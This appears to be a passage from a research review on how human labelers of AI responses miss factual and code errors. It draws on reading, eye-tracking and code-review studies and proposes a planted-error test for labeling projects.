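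Such errors are hard to notice when the wrong word suits the subject. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of asking where to bury the survivors of an air crash. Survivors and burials both belong in a story about a crash, so readers may not stop to think that survivors are alive. The wrong date in the Panama Canal reply also suits its subject. A labeler who knows that the canal opened in 1914 would probably notice "1514" but might miss "1924", which sounds like a reasonable date for a large engineering project.

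Reading skill makes some difference. In *Shallow semantic processing of text*, Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007) had people read about someone who was "bouncing all over" after taking too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Readers often failed to report that sedatives would have the opposite effect. Less skilled readers had particular trouble with self-contradictory phrases such as "tranquillizing stimulants", even though the two words were side by side.

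Eye-tracking studies of these errors have found much the same as studies of repeated words. Bohan and Sanford (2008), in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, found that an error in meaning disrupted people's eye movements only when they also reported noticing it. Bohan's thesis, which covers a longer series of experiments, found some signs that people unconsciously registered errors they did not report, but describes these effects as weak and in need of replication. Even when people noticed an error, their eyes reacted slightly late, so a project that looks for hesitation should also include the words after the error.

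Bohan also found that people noticed fewer errors when they had more to keep in mind, and that the instructions they received affected how many they noticed. Labelers must keep the user's request and the first response in mind while they read the second.

### Misses after a first typo

Like radiologists, proofreaders sometimes miss a second problem after finding a first. *Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading*, a 2019 conference abstract, describes two experiments in which people looked for typos, first in paragraphs and then in lists of words. Some typos were easy to spot, like "carpeb" for "carpet", and others were hard, like "mitsake" for "mistake". People who had found an easy typo were more likely to miss a hard one.

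Proofreaders who found an easy typo missed a harder one partly because they then searched less thoroughly. *Satisfaction of Search (SOS) impacts proofreading performance* (Barach, 2018) reports that after finding the easy typo, people reached the hard one sooner, spent less time on it and were less likely to look at it again. They also ended the search sooner after landing on it. People kept reading after the first discovery, but more hastily, and they could look at the second typo without noticing it.

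Preference labelers have even more reason to hurry than these proofreaders, who were supposed to find every typo. A labeler who finds a serious error in one response may already know which response they prefer. Stopping there affects the label less than any record of errors collected with it, since a box ticked for incorrect information would not show that the labeler had missed a second mistake.

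### Reading instructions change coverage and comprehension

Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One Page of Text*, measured how much instructions affect reading. They tracked the eye movements of 60 Swedish speakers who each read eight texts of 146 words, two under each of four instructions: read normally, read very thoroughly, skim, or look for spelling errors. Five comprehension questions followed each text. The table compares the last three instructions with normal reading, using times calculated from the study's statistical estimates.

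| Instruction | Time on the text | Comprehension score (out of 5) | Main change in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read thoroughly | About 32% longer | 0.35 higher | More returns to earlier lines |
| Skim | About 43% shorter | 0.69 lower | More skipped words and less rereading |
| Look for spelling errors | About 29% longer | 0.72 lower | Fewer skipped words and longer fixations |

People who checked for spelling errors looked at more of the words than people who skimmed, but understood just as little. Looking at most of the words in a response is therefore poor evidence that a labeler followed its argument, especially if the project asked them to watch for surface errors.

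The instructions also changed how people divided their time across the page. People reading normally spent more time near the top than near the bottom. So did people reading thoroughly, because they spent much of the extra time rereading earlier lines. People looking for spelling errors spread their time more evenly. If labelers behave the same way, telling them to read carefully might improve their understanding but still leave them paying little attention to the end of a response. Telling them to look for errors might make them pay more attention to the end, but what they notice there would depend on the kind of error they had in mind.

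The texts contained no spelling errors, so the study measured how people searched but not how many errors they found. The texts were also less than half as long as an average response in the NVIDIA project, and people may not search as evenly over several pages.

### Brain recordings of people who accepted false descriptions

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, studied missed errors in AI-written text using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity. Each of 27 participants looked at a picture for six seconds. The picture then disappeared, and a sentence describing it appeared one word at a time, with each word shown for 750 milliseconds. Participants then said whether the sentence matched the picture. A small AI model had written all the sentences, and half of them contained a false detail, such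 as a wrong object, number or position.

Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. The accuracy figures for different kinds of false detail imply that they missed about 12% of the false sentences and wrongly rejected about 20% of the true ones. They were clearly looking for errors, and each word stayed on the screen for about three times as long as a normal fixation, so skipping words cannot explain the misses.

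When participants noticed a false detail, their brains responded more strongly to the false word than to ordinary words. The difference began within about a tenth of a second and was still present more than half a second later. Researchers associate the early part with attention, the middle part with fitting a word's meaning into its context, and the late part with re-examining the sentence. When participants accepted a false detail, their brain responses to the false word did not differ significantly from their responses to true words.

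Software trained on the recordings gave a similar result. It scored 0.94 at telling true words from false words that participants had noticed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For false words that participants had missed, it scored 0.53.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fluent, plausible errors can fail to trigger the brain's usual checking process. The data are consistent with this, but they do not show that the missed words had no effect on the brain. Each participant missed only about seven false sentences, and the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences. Responses to noticed and missed errors did not differ significantly at around 400 milliseconds, when the brain is thought to process meaning, and the researchers suggest that participants may have registered some missed errors without being aware of them.

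Readers may also have missed errors because they hadn't looked closely enough at the picture. Someone who never noticed how many cups were on a table could read "three cups" correctly and have no reason to object. Similarly, a labeler who skipped part of a document could look straight at a false statement about that part and miss the error.

### Errors in AI responses that labelers are likely to read and not notice

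Language models rarely misspell words or repeat them by accident, so AI responses contain few of the errors that readers catch most easily. A typical factual error is a plausible but wrong detail in a fluent sentence, which is much closer to the question about Moses and the Ark than to a typo. The examples below apply the research to the Panama Canal reply.

| Error | Example | Would a labeler who reads it notice? |
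|---|---|---|
| A word repeated by accident | "The canal canal crosses high ground" | Usually |
| A detail that clashes with the subject | The canal opened in 1514 | Probably, with a rough idea of the history |
| A wrong detail that suits the subject | The canal opened in 1924 | Often not, even if they know the right date |
| Small words in the wrong places | Water flows "from the chamber to the lake" to raise a ship | They may read it as the lake filling the chamber |

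Mistakes in small words like "from" and "to" are perhaps the most worrying for explanations and instructions. People quite often read "The ball fell from the floor to the table" as saying that the ball fell from the table to the floor, because speakers are known to mix up such words. If a reply about how locks work contained a similar mistake, a labeler who already understands locks could correct it in the same way and rate the reply as clear and accurate, while a user who doesn't understand them could believe what it says.

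The miss rates in these experiments are not estimates for labelers. Most participants read one sentence at a time and expected a question about errors. Labelers read hundreds of words and have to choose the better response, so they probably notice fewer errors of the same difficulty. But they can reread a response, compare it with another and sometimes search the web, which could help them catch errors that participants had no way to check.

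## Where code reviewers look and which defects they miss

Some of the responses that labelers compare contain code, and a mistake in code can look exactly like working code. Software teams try to catch such mistakes through code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes for defects before they go into use. Code reviewers resemble labelers more than proofreaders do, because they read whole documents instead of single sentences and usually aren't told how many defects to expect, if any. Unlike labelers, though, they rarely have a second version to compare.

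### Skimming the whole program first

*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) describes a small, early eye-tracking experiment on code review. The researchers recorded five graduate students as they each reviewed six programs of 12 to 23 lines. The students knew that each program contained one logic error, and they had five minutes to find it. The researchers kept 27 of the 30 recordings.

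The students tended to skim the whole program before studying any part closely, and looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review. The researchers timed this first scan, which ended when a student had looked at 80% of the lines. When the scan took less than four-fifths of the average time, students needed up to two and a half times as long as average to find the defect. When they scanned for longer, they found it faster than average. This is a little surprising, because the scan counts toward the total time. Uwano and colleagues suggest that a careful first reading helps people pick out suspicious lines, while hasty readers get stuck on irrelevant ones.

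With only five students, one or two hasty readers could have produced this pattern. The experiment also measured how quickly people found a defect they knew was there, not how often they would miss one in ordinary work. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012) tested the idea again in another small study, *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*. Their experts performed better than novices but had shorter scan times. A short scan may therefore reflect haste in one person and skill in another, and these results are not a good reason to tell everyone to scan for longer.

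The finding that reviewers skim first seems more reliable than the finding that links skimming with speed. Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*, used models of how radiologists search images to study 34 people reviewing programs of up to 50 lines. Both novices and experts seemed to begin with a quick overview and then examine possible errors more closely. A labeler who read this way would at least reach the last paragraph of a response, which many labelers seem to neglect.

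### Looking at a defect without finding it

Programmers often look at the faulty line and still don't find the fault. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) gave 21 programmers, nearly all of them students, up to half an hour to find each of several bugs in large programs. The programmers identified exactly the right place in about 18% of their attempts. In the less successful attempts, they often looked at least briefly at a line that would have been a correct answer. Successful programmers tended to spend longer on the faulty line or go back to it. The task was debugging rather than code review, since the programmers already had a bug report describing what was going wrong.

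In *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training*, Riegel Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues (2024) asked 12 security professionals to find the weaknesses in five short pieces of code, a task closer to review. All 12 found the weakness that exposed a database to a well-known type of attack. Only two found the one that let the program write outside the memory reserved for it, even though participants looked at the faulty lines for an average of 51 seconds. Those two people can hardly account for such a high average, so some of the others must have looked at the lines for a long time and missed the problem.

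Riegel Correia and colleagues also report that people who missed a weakness looked at the faulty lines for longer, on average, than people who found it. This is the opposite of what Smith and colleagues saw, but the evidence for it is weak. Riegel Correia and colleagues write that most of their heat maps suggested the reverse, and they present one map as showing the gaze of people who missed the database weakness, even though nobody missed it.

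Both patterns are plausible, because a reviewer may linger on a line either to confirm a fault they have spotted or to work out what the line does. A long dwell time on a defect is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer recognised it, as it was for nodules.

None of the studies in this section reports what share of missed defects reviewers never looked at, so there is no figure for code comparable to the 30% from the 1978 X-ray study. Smith and colleagues have released their recordings, from which someone could calculate the share for debugging.

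### Moving a defect from the first file to the last

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that reviewers miss defects because of where the defects appear. The study began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular GitHub projects. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that other developers can comment on before the project accepts it. It often covers several files, which GitHub lists in alphabetical order.

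Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained only tests. The correlation was weak (-0.20). *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found an even weaker correlation (-0.12) in reviews of a large commercial program. But a small drop per file can add up. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a post on the blog Shape of Code that reanalysed the GitHub data, estimated that comments fell by about 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50).

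Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed defects. A reviewer may explain a recurring problem in the first file and not repeat it, or the files early in the alphabet may need more work. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) makes a similar point, that reviewers' activity should not be equated with their effectiveness.

Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to measure missed defects directly. They wrote a change covering five files of 44 to 63 lines each and planted a defect in two of them:

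- **The discount defect.** A note in the code promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The code gave it only to levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got nothing.
- **The shipping defect.** The code listed a shipping rate for each of several countries. Each entry should end with the word "break", which tells the program to stop there. The entry for the UK had no "break", so the program carried on and also applied the surcharge for unlisted countries.

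The researchers randomly assigned 106 people, most of them software developers, to review one of two versions of the code. One version had the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other reversed that order. The researchers told everyone to review the code as they normally would, and none of the participants knew about the defects.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
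|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues describe the result for the discount defect as 64% lower odds. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who did not, so they fell from 1.55 (34/22) to 0.56 (18/32). The chance of finding the defect fell by about 41%, from 61% to 36%, which is easy to confuse with the drop in odds. *Does Order Matter?* makes a related mistake when it cites the experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, and it omits that the result held for only one of the two defects.

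This is stronger evidence than a correlation between gaze and success. In the gaze studies, people chose where to look, so those who looked longer at a defect may have been better programmers or may already have noticed it. Here, the reviewers who saw the discount file last were chosen at random. The defect was the same in both versions and the two groups had similar experience, so the defect's difficulty and the reviewers' skill are unlikely to explain the difference.

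The two files swapped places, so people who got the discount defect last got the shipping defect first. If finding one defect made people careless about the next, that could have contributed to the result. But 26 people found both, and about 25 would be expected if the two discoveries were independent (52 × 50 / 106). This doesn't rule out a small effect of carelessness, because skilled reviewers should find both defects more often than chance would predict, which could hide it.

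The experiment gives less evidence about why people missed the discount defect when it came last. Software recorded that the first file was on the screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Six minutes is plenty of time to read about 45 lines, so most people probably had time to read the last file, but they may have skipped parts of it or read it all with less care. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention may decline over a series of items, or that the earlier files may use up working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind during a task.

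The researchers also excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Some reviewers at work are surely that hasty, so detection rates in practice could be lower than in the study.

Most participants (73%) said that the position of the discount defect had not affected whether they found it. Many may have been right about their own reviews, since moving the file changed the detection rate by 25 percentage points and most people could have had the same result either way. But anyone who relied on their answers would have concluded that file order didn't matter.

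### Why position might matter for one defect and not another

Fregnan and colleagues found no significant effect of position on whether reviewers found the shipping defect, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The odds of finding this defect were 1.44 times as high when its file came first, with a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, of 0.7 to 3.1. That interval includes 2.75, the odds ratio for the discount defect, so position may have affected detection of both defects equally, and the observed difference may be due to chance.

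If the difference is real, it could come from the kind of thinking each defect requires. To find the discount defect, a reviewer must remember the rule in the note and check what the code does at exactly level 2. A tired reviewer might read both the rule and the code but skip this step. The missing "break" is a gap in a repeated pattern, and whether reviewers notice it may depend on whether they know to look for it, regardless of where it appears. About half of the participants found each defect, so the missing "break" was not simply easier to find.

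If this explanation is right, labelers would be most likely to miss errors that come near the end of a response and take some working out to spot, such as a wrong limit or a faulty last step in a calculation. Nobody has tested this with labelers.

### Do people look harder at code written by AI?

Labelers know they are judging AI responses, which could make them more suspicious or more trusting. Research on code has produced mixed results.

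An early study, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), found that people paid less attention to AI code. Students wrote a simple game, partly with another person and partly with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types. In the 15 usable eye recordings, they spent an average of 585 milliseconds on each word or symbol when they worked with Copilot, compared with 696 when they typed with a human partner beside them and 664 when they watched the partner type. Al Madi suggests that the students may have relied too much on the AI. But people also look at code for different reasons while they are writing it, and the study did not measure how many defects the students caught. AI coding tools have changed so much since 2022 that the study is now mainly of historical interest.

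Knowing that code came from an AI may make people check it more carefully. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three projects containing faulty code from Copilot. They told only half of them where the code came from, and 11 of the other 14 did not realise that an AI had written it. The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the uninformed group. They also spent longer looking, with fixations totalling 254 seconds per task compared with 207.

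The extra looking may have helped the informed group, but they also seemed to use Copilot more often while making repairs. Everyone could also run the code and see what went wrong. A labeler who only reads a program lacks that help, so the 58% probably overestimates what reading alone would achieve.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment, in which 32 software practitioners reviewed four files averaging 77 lines. People had written all the code, but labels described some pieces as AI-generated and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each piece carried a label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they read it came from the label, not the code.

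Participants looked longer at labelled code. The difference was negligible for short, simple pieces, but for one 25-line piece it was about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of more thorough reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

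That conclusion depends heavily on jump length, which is a narrow measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads every line twice is arguably more thorough than someone who reads every line once, but their jumps are about the same length. The label may also have added time because it gave participants a prompt to compare with the code.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not score which faults participants found. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI label makes people look longer at complicated code, but no evidence on whether this helps them catch more errors.

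### Defects that are not in any one line

Like a contradiction between two sentences, some defects in code lie in the relation between lines that each look correct. One of the programs that Uwano and colleagues used was supposed to add up five numbers. In plain English, it did this:

1. Set aside a place in memory for the total.
2. Ask the user for a number.
3. Add the number to the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the user has given five numbers.
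5. Show the total.

Every step is reasonable, but the program can give the wrong answer because it never sets the total to zero. The total starts as whatever was already in that part of memory. A reviewer could look at every line and still miss the defect. To find it, they have to reach step 3, ask what the total was before the first addition, and connect this with step 1.

The lines can also be much further apart. In one of the bugs that Smith and colleagues used, code in one file reserved some memory, and code in another file deleted the only record of where that memory was without releasing it first. One participant correctly reported that the program never released the memory and named the line that reserved it, but did not work out where the release should have happened. The graders gave this answer three out of five. An eye tracker could have confirmed that the participant looked at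 the line that reserved the memory, but the bug also involved the code in the second file.

Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects spread over several places. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other defects.

Eye movements between the relevant lines are better evidence that a reviewer compared them than separate fixations on each line. Uwano and colleagues noticed that reviewers who reached the first use of a variable (a named value such as the total) often looked back at the line that introduced it, doing so for 52% of the variables. However, the researchers found no significant link between looking back and performance, and a reviewer with a good memory may not need to look back.

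A project that records how labelers read code could interpret the results roughly as follows:

| Record for a defect that depends on two lines | Likely meaning if the labeler did not report it |
|---|---|
| No fixation on one of the lines | A search error, unless they took in the line from the side |
| Fixations on both, but no movement between them | They may not have compared the lines, or may have done it from memory |
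| Repeated movement between them | They probably compared the lines but did not recognise the defect |

A program can run perfectly and still not do what the user asked, and a labeler can find that error only by comparing the program with the request. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, seven of the 32 practitioners treated the prompt as a requirement to check the code against, and their eyes moved repeatedly between the two. Others read the prompt first as background, then turned to the code and looked back less often. Both groups looked at the prompt and the code, so a coverage figure alone would not have distinguished them.

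## Testing labelers with planted errors

To measure how many errors labelers miss, researchers have to know which errors the responses contain. One way is to plant some, record whether labelers look at them, and ask afterwards what they noticed. Many projects already use a cruder version, the attention check, which is an item with an answer so obvious that only someone who isn't reading should get it wrong.

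### What attention checks show

Some attention checks simply tell labelers which answer to select. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), every bundle of 30 items included three of these checks, and the researchers dropped a bundle if the labeler failed two. Other checks use deliberately bad responses. For *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues altered responses so that they deserved low scores, and removed labelers who repeatedly failed to notice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of training tasks were attention tests. Labelers who failed two had to leave, and a group of 500 could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of its tests.

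Checks like these catch careless work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed checks or other abnormal behaviour. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives examples of what can get through without such checks, including high scores for responses that only repeated the user's prompt.

Passing a check is much weaker evidence of careful reading. One check in *Real-World Summarization* was a one-sentence advertisement for a hotel in Dubai that promised views across the Hudson River. A labeler could pass it and still skip the last three paragraphs of a long response. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a labeler who passed the attention checks but had an average agreement score of only 0.13 with the other labelers on which comments portrayed immigrants negatively, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labeler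 may have been careless or may have understood the question differently, but the checks didn't detect either problem.

Labelers may also fail a check despite looking for errors. Only 24% of the crowd workers in *Real-World Summarization* passed, even though passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. Many had marked correct text as wrong, and the researchers suspect that they struggled to find the supporting passage in a long description. Two AI models passed the same checks, so a worker who pasted the text into a chatbot might have passed without reading it.

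Consistent results don't show that labelers look at errors either, since labelers can miss the same ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026) kept only labels that passed quality filters, including a question with a verifiable answer. Two random halves of these labels gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97.

### Writing the test comparisons

A data team could adapt the method Findeis and colleagues used to make 100 pairs of factual answers, with each answer five or eight sentences long. In one answer of each pair, they changed one to three facts, such as names, numbers or dates, without changing the style. They corrected any obvious errors in the other. But the two answers also differed in other ways, and if an answer contains three errors, the team can't tell from a preference for the other answer which of them the labeler noticed.

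A cleaner test plants one error at a time and uses two copies of each comparison. In one copy, the Panama Canal reply correctly says that the canal opened in 1914, and in the other it says 1924. The competing reply is the same in both copies and doesn't mention the date. Each labeler sees only one copy, because seeing both would draw their attention to the date. The correct copy also shows how often labelers report an error that isn't there.

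The errors should resemble those that the project's AI models make. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers, including numbers that contradicted other parts of the paper, claims that went beyond the results, and reversed statements. The table adapts these errors to the canal reply and adds omissions.

| Type | Correct text | Planted version | What the labeler has to look at |
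|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | "opened to shipping in August 1914" | "August 1924" | The date |
| Contradiction | "about 26 metres" in two places | "36 metres" in one of them | Both figures |
| Overstated claim | "a larger set of locks followed in 2016" | "which ended all delays" added at the end | The added words |
| Omission | "the gates close behind it" | These words left out | The whole explanation |

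Omissions, which need a separate score, may also be the hardest errors to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions.

AI can write the errors, but people should check them. Reviewers for *FLAWS* (2025) checked 59 errors inserted into scientific papers by each of two models, and accepted 90% of one model's and 97% of the other's. At those rates, between 7 and 20 of every 200 planted errors would not be errors, and labelers who rightly ignored them would seem to have missed errors.

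A planted error should also be impossible to spot from style alone, but possible to find with the right evidence. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) applied both rules to a test of AI models that judge answers about videos. A model added visual errors of graded severity to correct answers, keeping the length, tone and structure. The researchers rejected a set of answers if two other models could both rank the answers correctly without the video, or if a third could not do so with the video. People agreed with the intended preference in 93% of the 152 pairs they checked. An equivalent check for labelers is to have one person look for the error without a source and another look for it with one.

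A small trial with the kind of people who will do the labeling is also worthwhile. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a trial in which a programmer and two psychologists read a software specification with three planted problems and no hint that they were planted. All three readers noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a security weakness.

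### A procedure for the test

1. Write four versions of each comparison, with the sentence about the canal's opening early or late in the reply and the date right or wrong. Keep everything else the same.
2. Assign the versions to labelers at random, and show each labeler only one version. Also randomise which reply appears on the left.
3. Mix the test comparisons into ordinary work, so that errors are about as common as usual.
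4. Record reading until the labeler submits a preference.
5. Ask for the preference first, in the project's usual words.
6. Hide the replies and ask whether anything in them was false. Then show them again so that the labeler can point to the error.
7. When the labeler has finished all the work, show the planted sentences among true ones and ask which are false.

Labelers give their preference first because a question about errors would send them looking for errors. Step 6 hides the replies so that labelers can't go back and search for the error once they are asked about it. They have to answer from memory, so some will forget a small error they noticed. The last step identifies errors that a labeler could not have recognised from memory. The team should remove the test comparisons before training a reward model, or the model may learn to favour replies with the wrong date.

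### An example with 200 planted errors

Suppose that 20 labelers each see ten planted errors, with these invented results:

| | Noticed | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| Never looked at | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 84 | 116 | 200 |

Labelers missed 116 errors and had never looked at 60 of them, or 52%. (In the notation used for the radiology figures, *a* is 30%, *b* is 100% and *c* is 52%.)

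Labelers noticed only 60% of the errors they looked at. If they read everything and noticed the same share of all 200 errors, they would notice 120 and miss 80. Misses would fall by 36, or 31%, even though about half of the misses were errors they hadn't looked at.

Even this is probably a best case. Labelers may skip a passage because it is dense or technical, which would also make its errors harder to notice. Those who skip the most may also read the least attentively, and labelers made to read to the end may do so half-heartedly. If labelers noticed only 30% of the errors in the passages they now skip, they would find 18 of the 60 and still miss 98 overall.

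### Putting the same error early or late

Random position helps to test whether the errors that labelers skip are harder to notice. Suppose that half of the 200 errors appeared early in the reply and half appeared late:

| Position | Errors | Looked at | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 90 | 54 |
| Late | 100 | 50 | 30 |

The same errors appear in both positions, and labelers are randomly assigned to see one version or the other. The errors should therefore be about equally difficult, and the labelers about equally skilled, in the two rows. Moving the errors to the start led labelers to look at 40 more and notice 24 more. Labelers therefore noticed an estimated 60% (24/40) of the errors that they looked at when placed at the start but would have skipped at the end.

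If labelers had instead noticed 48 early errors and 36 late ones, the totals would be the same, with 140 errors looked at and 84 noticed. But looking at 40 more errors would have led labelers to notice only 12 more, or 30%, so getting them to read more would help about half as much. Without randomizing the errors' positions, the two cases would look identical.

The estimate does not cover errors that a labeler would skip in either position, and it assumes that no labeler skips an error at the start that they would have read at the end. With 100 errors in each position, a 95% confidence interval around the 60% runs from roughly 30% to 90%, so a team would need a much larger test to tell the two cases apart.

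The method works only if an error's position affects whether labelers notice it solely by changing whether they look at it, which may not be true. A wrong date in the opening sentence can seem central to the answer, so labelers may be more likely to check, remember and report it. If this added eight discoveries to the early row, the calculation would give 80% (32 divided by 40) instead of 60%, and the team would overestimate the benefit of more reading. Labelers may also be less alert near the end, which the experiment on file order in code review could not rule out.

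To reduce the problem, the team can put the early error in the second paragraph instead of the opening sentence, and choose details that are equally minor in both places. It can also show other labelers the error in each position and ask how serious it is. If they rate the early error as more serious, the estimate is probably too high.

### Changing the rule for "looked at"

The 52% depends on what counts as a look. The table below varies only that definition, so labelers still notice 84 errors and miss 116. The counts are invented, but the time limits come from de Langis and colleagues, who used one second for whole sections and 160 milliseconds for single words.

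| Rule | Looked at | Noticed without a recorded look | Share of misses never looked at | Expected misses if labelers looked at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second in the paragraph | 170 | 0 | 26% | 101 |
| 160 milliseconds on any word in the sentence | 140 | 0 | 52% | 80 |
| 160 milliseconds on the wrong word itself | 110 | 6 | 72% | 58 |

Each figure in the last column assumes that labelers would notice errors in skipped text at the same rate as errors they looked at under that rule. A stricter rule makes reading seem more important in two ways. It moves some misses into the "never looked at" group, and it raises the share of looked-at errors that labelers noticed, from 49% under the first rule to 71% under the last.

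Labelers noticed six errors without a recorded look. Someone who can point to a wrong date and say what is wrong with it has almost certainly read it, so the strictest rule must be discarding some real looks. There is no equally clear sign that a rule is too loose. The team should therefore choose its main rule before it sees the results, and report the results under the other rules as well.

### How precise is the 52%?

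The 95% confidence interval is 43% to 61% if the 116 misses are treated as independent, which they are not. A labeler who always stops reading halfway will add several unread errors to the total, and everyone who sees a very obscure error may miss it.

The 20 labelers missed an average of 5.8 errors each. If the correlation between one labeler's misses is 0.2 (an invented but plausible figure), the variance is 1 + (5.8 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.96 times as large as it would be for independent misses. The 116 misses then contain about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the interval for the share of misses that were unread errors widens to between 39% and 64%.

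A team can estimate the interval by resampling. It draws 20 labelers at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each labeler's results together. It then recalculates the percentage, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting percentages. Studies of planted errors also resample other groups of related results. For example, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers because each contained several errors. A labeling project should resample both labelers and errors, since several people judge each error.

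Recruiting more labelers is better than giving each labeler more errors. With the same correlation and the same 200 judgments, 40 labelers who saw five errors each would narrow the interval to between 41% and 62%.

### How the test can mislead

Planted errors that are too obvious exaggerate the share of misses that come from not reading. If labelers looked at the same 140 errors but noticed 95% of them, they would miss only seven of those. The 60 errors they never looked at would then make up 90% of all misses. If nearly everyone who looks at an error notices it, even after a brief look, the planted errors may be too obvious.

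The severity of an error can greatly affect how often people object to it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 people with teaching experience an AI model's scores for teaching videos and asked how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had replaced some scores with wrong ones. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted. Participants disagreed with 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off.

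Overall, participants disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. If participants who noticed nothing wrong still disagreed 10% of the time, they caught about 38% of the planted scores. A labeling test needs correct copies to measure this baseline rate of disagreement.

The planted scores may also have been easier to catch than real mistakes. Dong and colleagues dropped eight of the original 34 because the experts' ratings did not clearly agree or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. This makes sense in a test of attention, but it leaves out mistakes like a real one in a biology video, which put DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they did not know enough to judge it.

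Automated checks can catch a much larger share of planted errors than of real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that holds back doubtful AI answers to questions about databases. Checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of planted errors, although the system would have held back some of those answers anyway. The system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced on its own. Labelers may not show the same gap, but a team can find out by having specialists mark real errors in a sample of responses, then comparing how often labelers notice those errors and planted ones.

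Labelers may also work out that some errors are planted, especially once they are asked about them. If so, after the first question they will probably read more of each reply, take longer and report more errors, including errors in the correct copies. The change should show up between each labeler's first test comparison and later ones. It helps to ask the question after only some comparisons and to include ordinary ones with no planted error.

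Airport screening software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, but screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* said that some of the images looked artificial or showed a weapon where no terrorist would put it. A planted sentence can also stand out if it doesn't match the style of the rest of the reply. A sign of this is that labelers notice planted errors much more often than real errors of the same type.

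Planting too many errors can make labelers seem better than they are, since rare targets are easier to miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects as targets become rarer, so a test with too many errors could underestimate how much labelers normally skip.

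*How one block of trials influences the next* reports that, for people judging pictures of skin lesions, the effect can carry over from one batch to the next. Labelers who have just finished a batch full of errors may therefore read the next batch differently than usual.

To check for this, a team can give one group of labelers many planted errors and another group few. If frequency matters, the first group will read more, miss a smaller share of the errors and report more false ones in the correct copies. A realistic error rate requires a lot of reading, though. If 5% of comparisons contain an error, each labeler has to judge 200 to see ten, which would take about seven hours at the length of NVIDIA's comparisons. Using more labelers, with fewer errors each, spreads out this work and makes the result more precise.

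Finally, labelers may notice an error and forgive it. If so, the data will include labelers who chose the reply with 1924 and then pointed out that the date was wrong.

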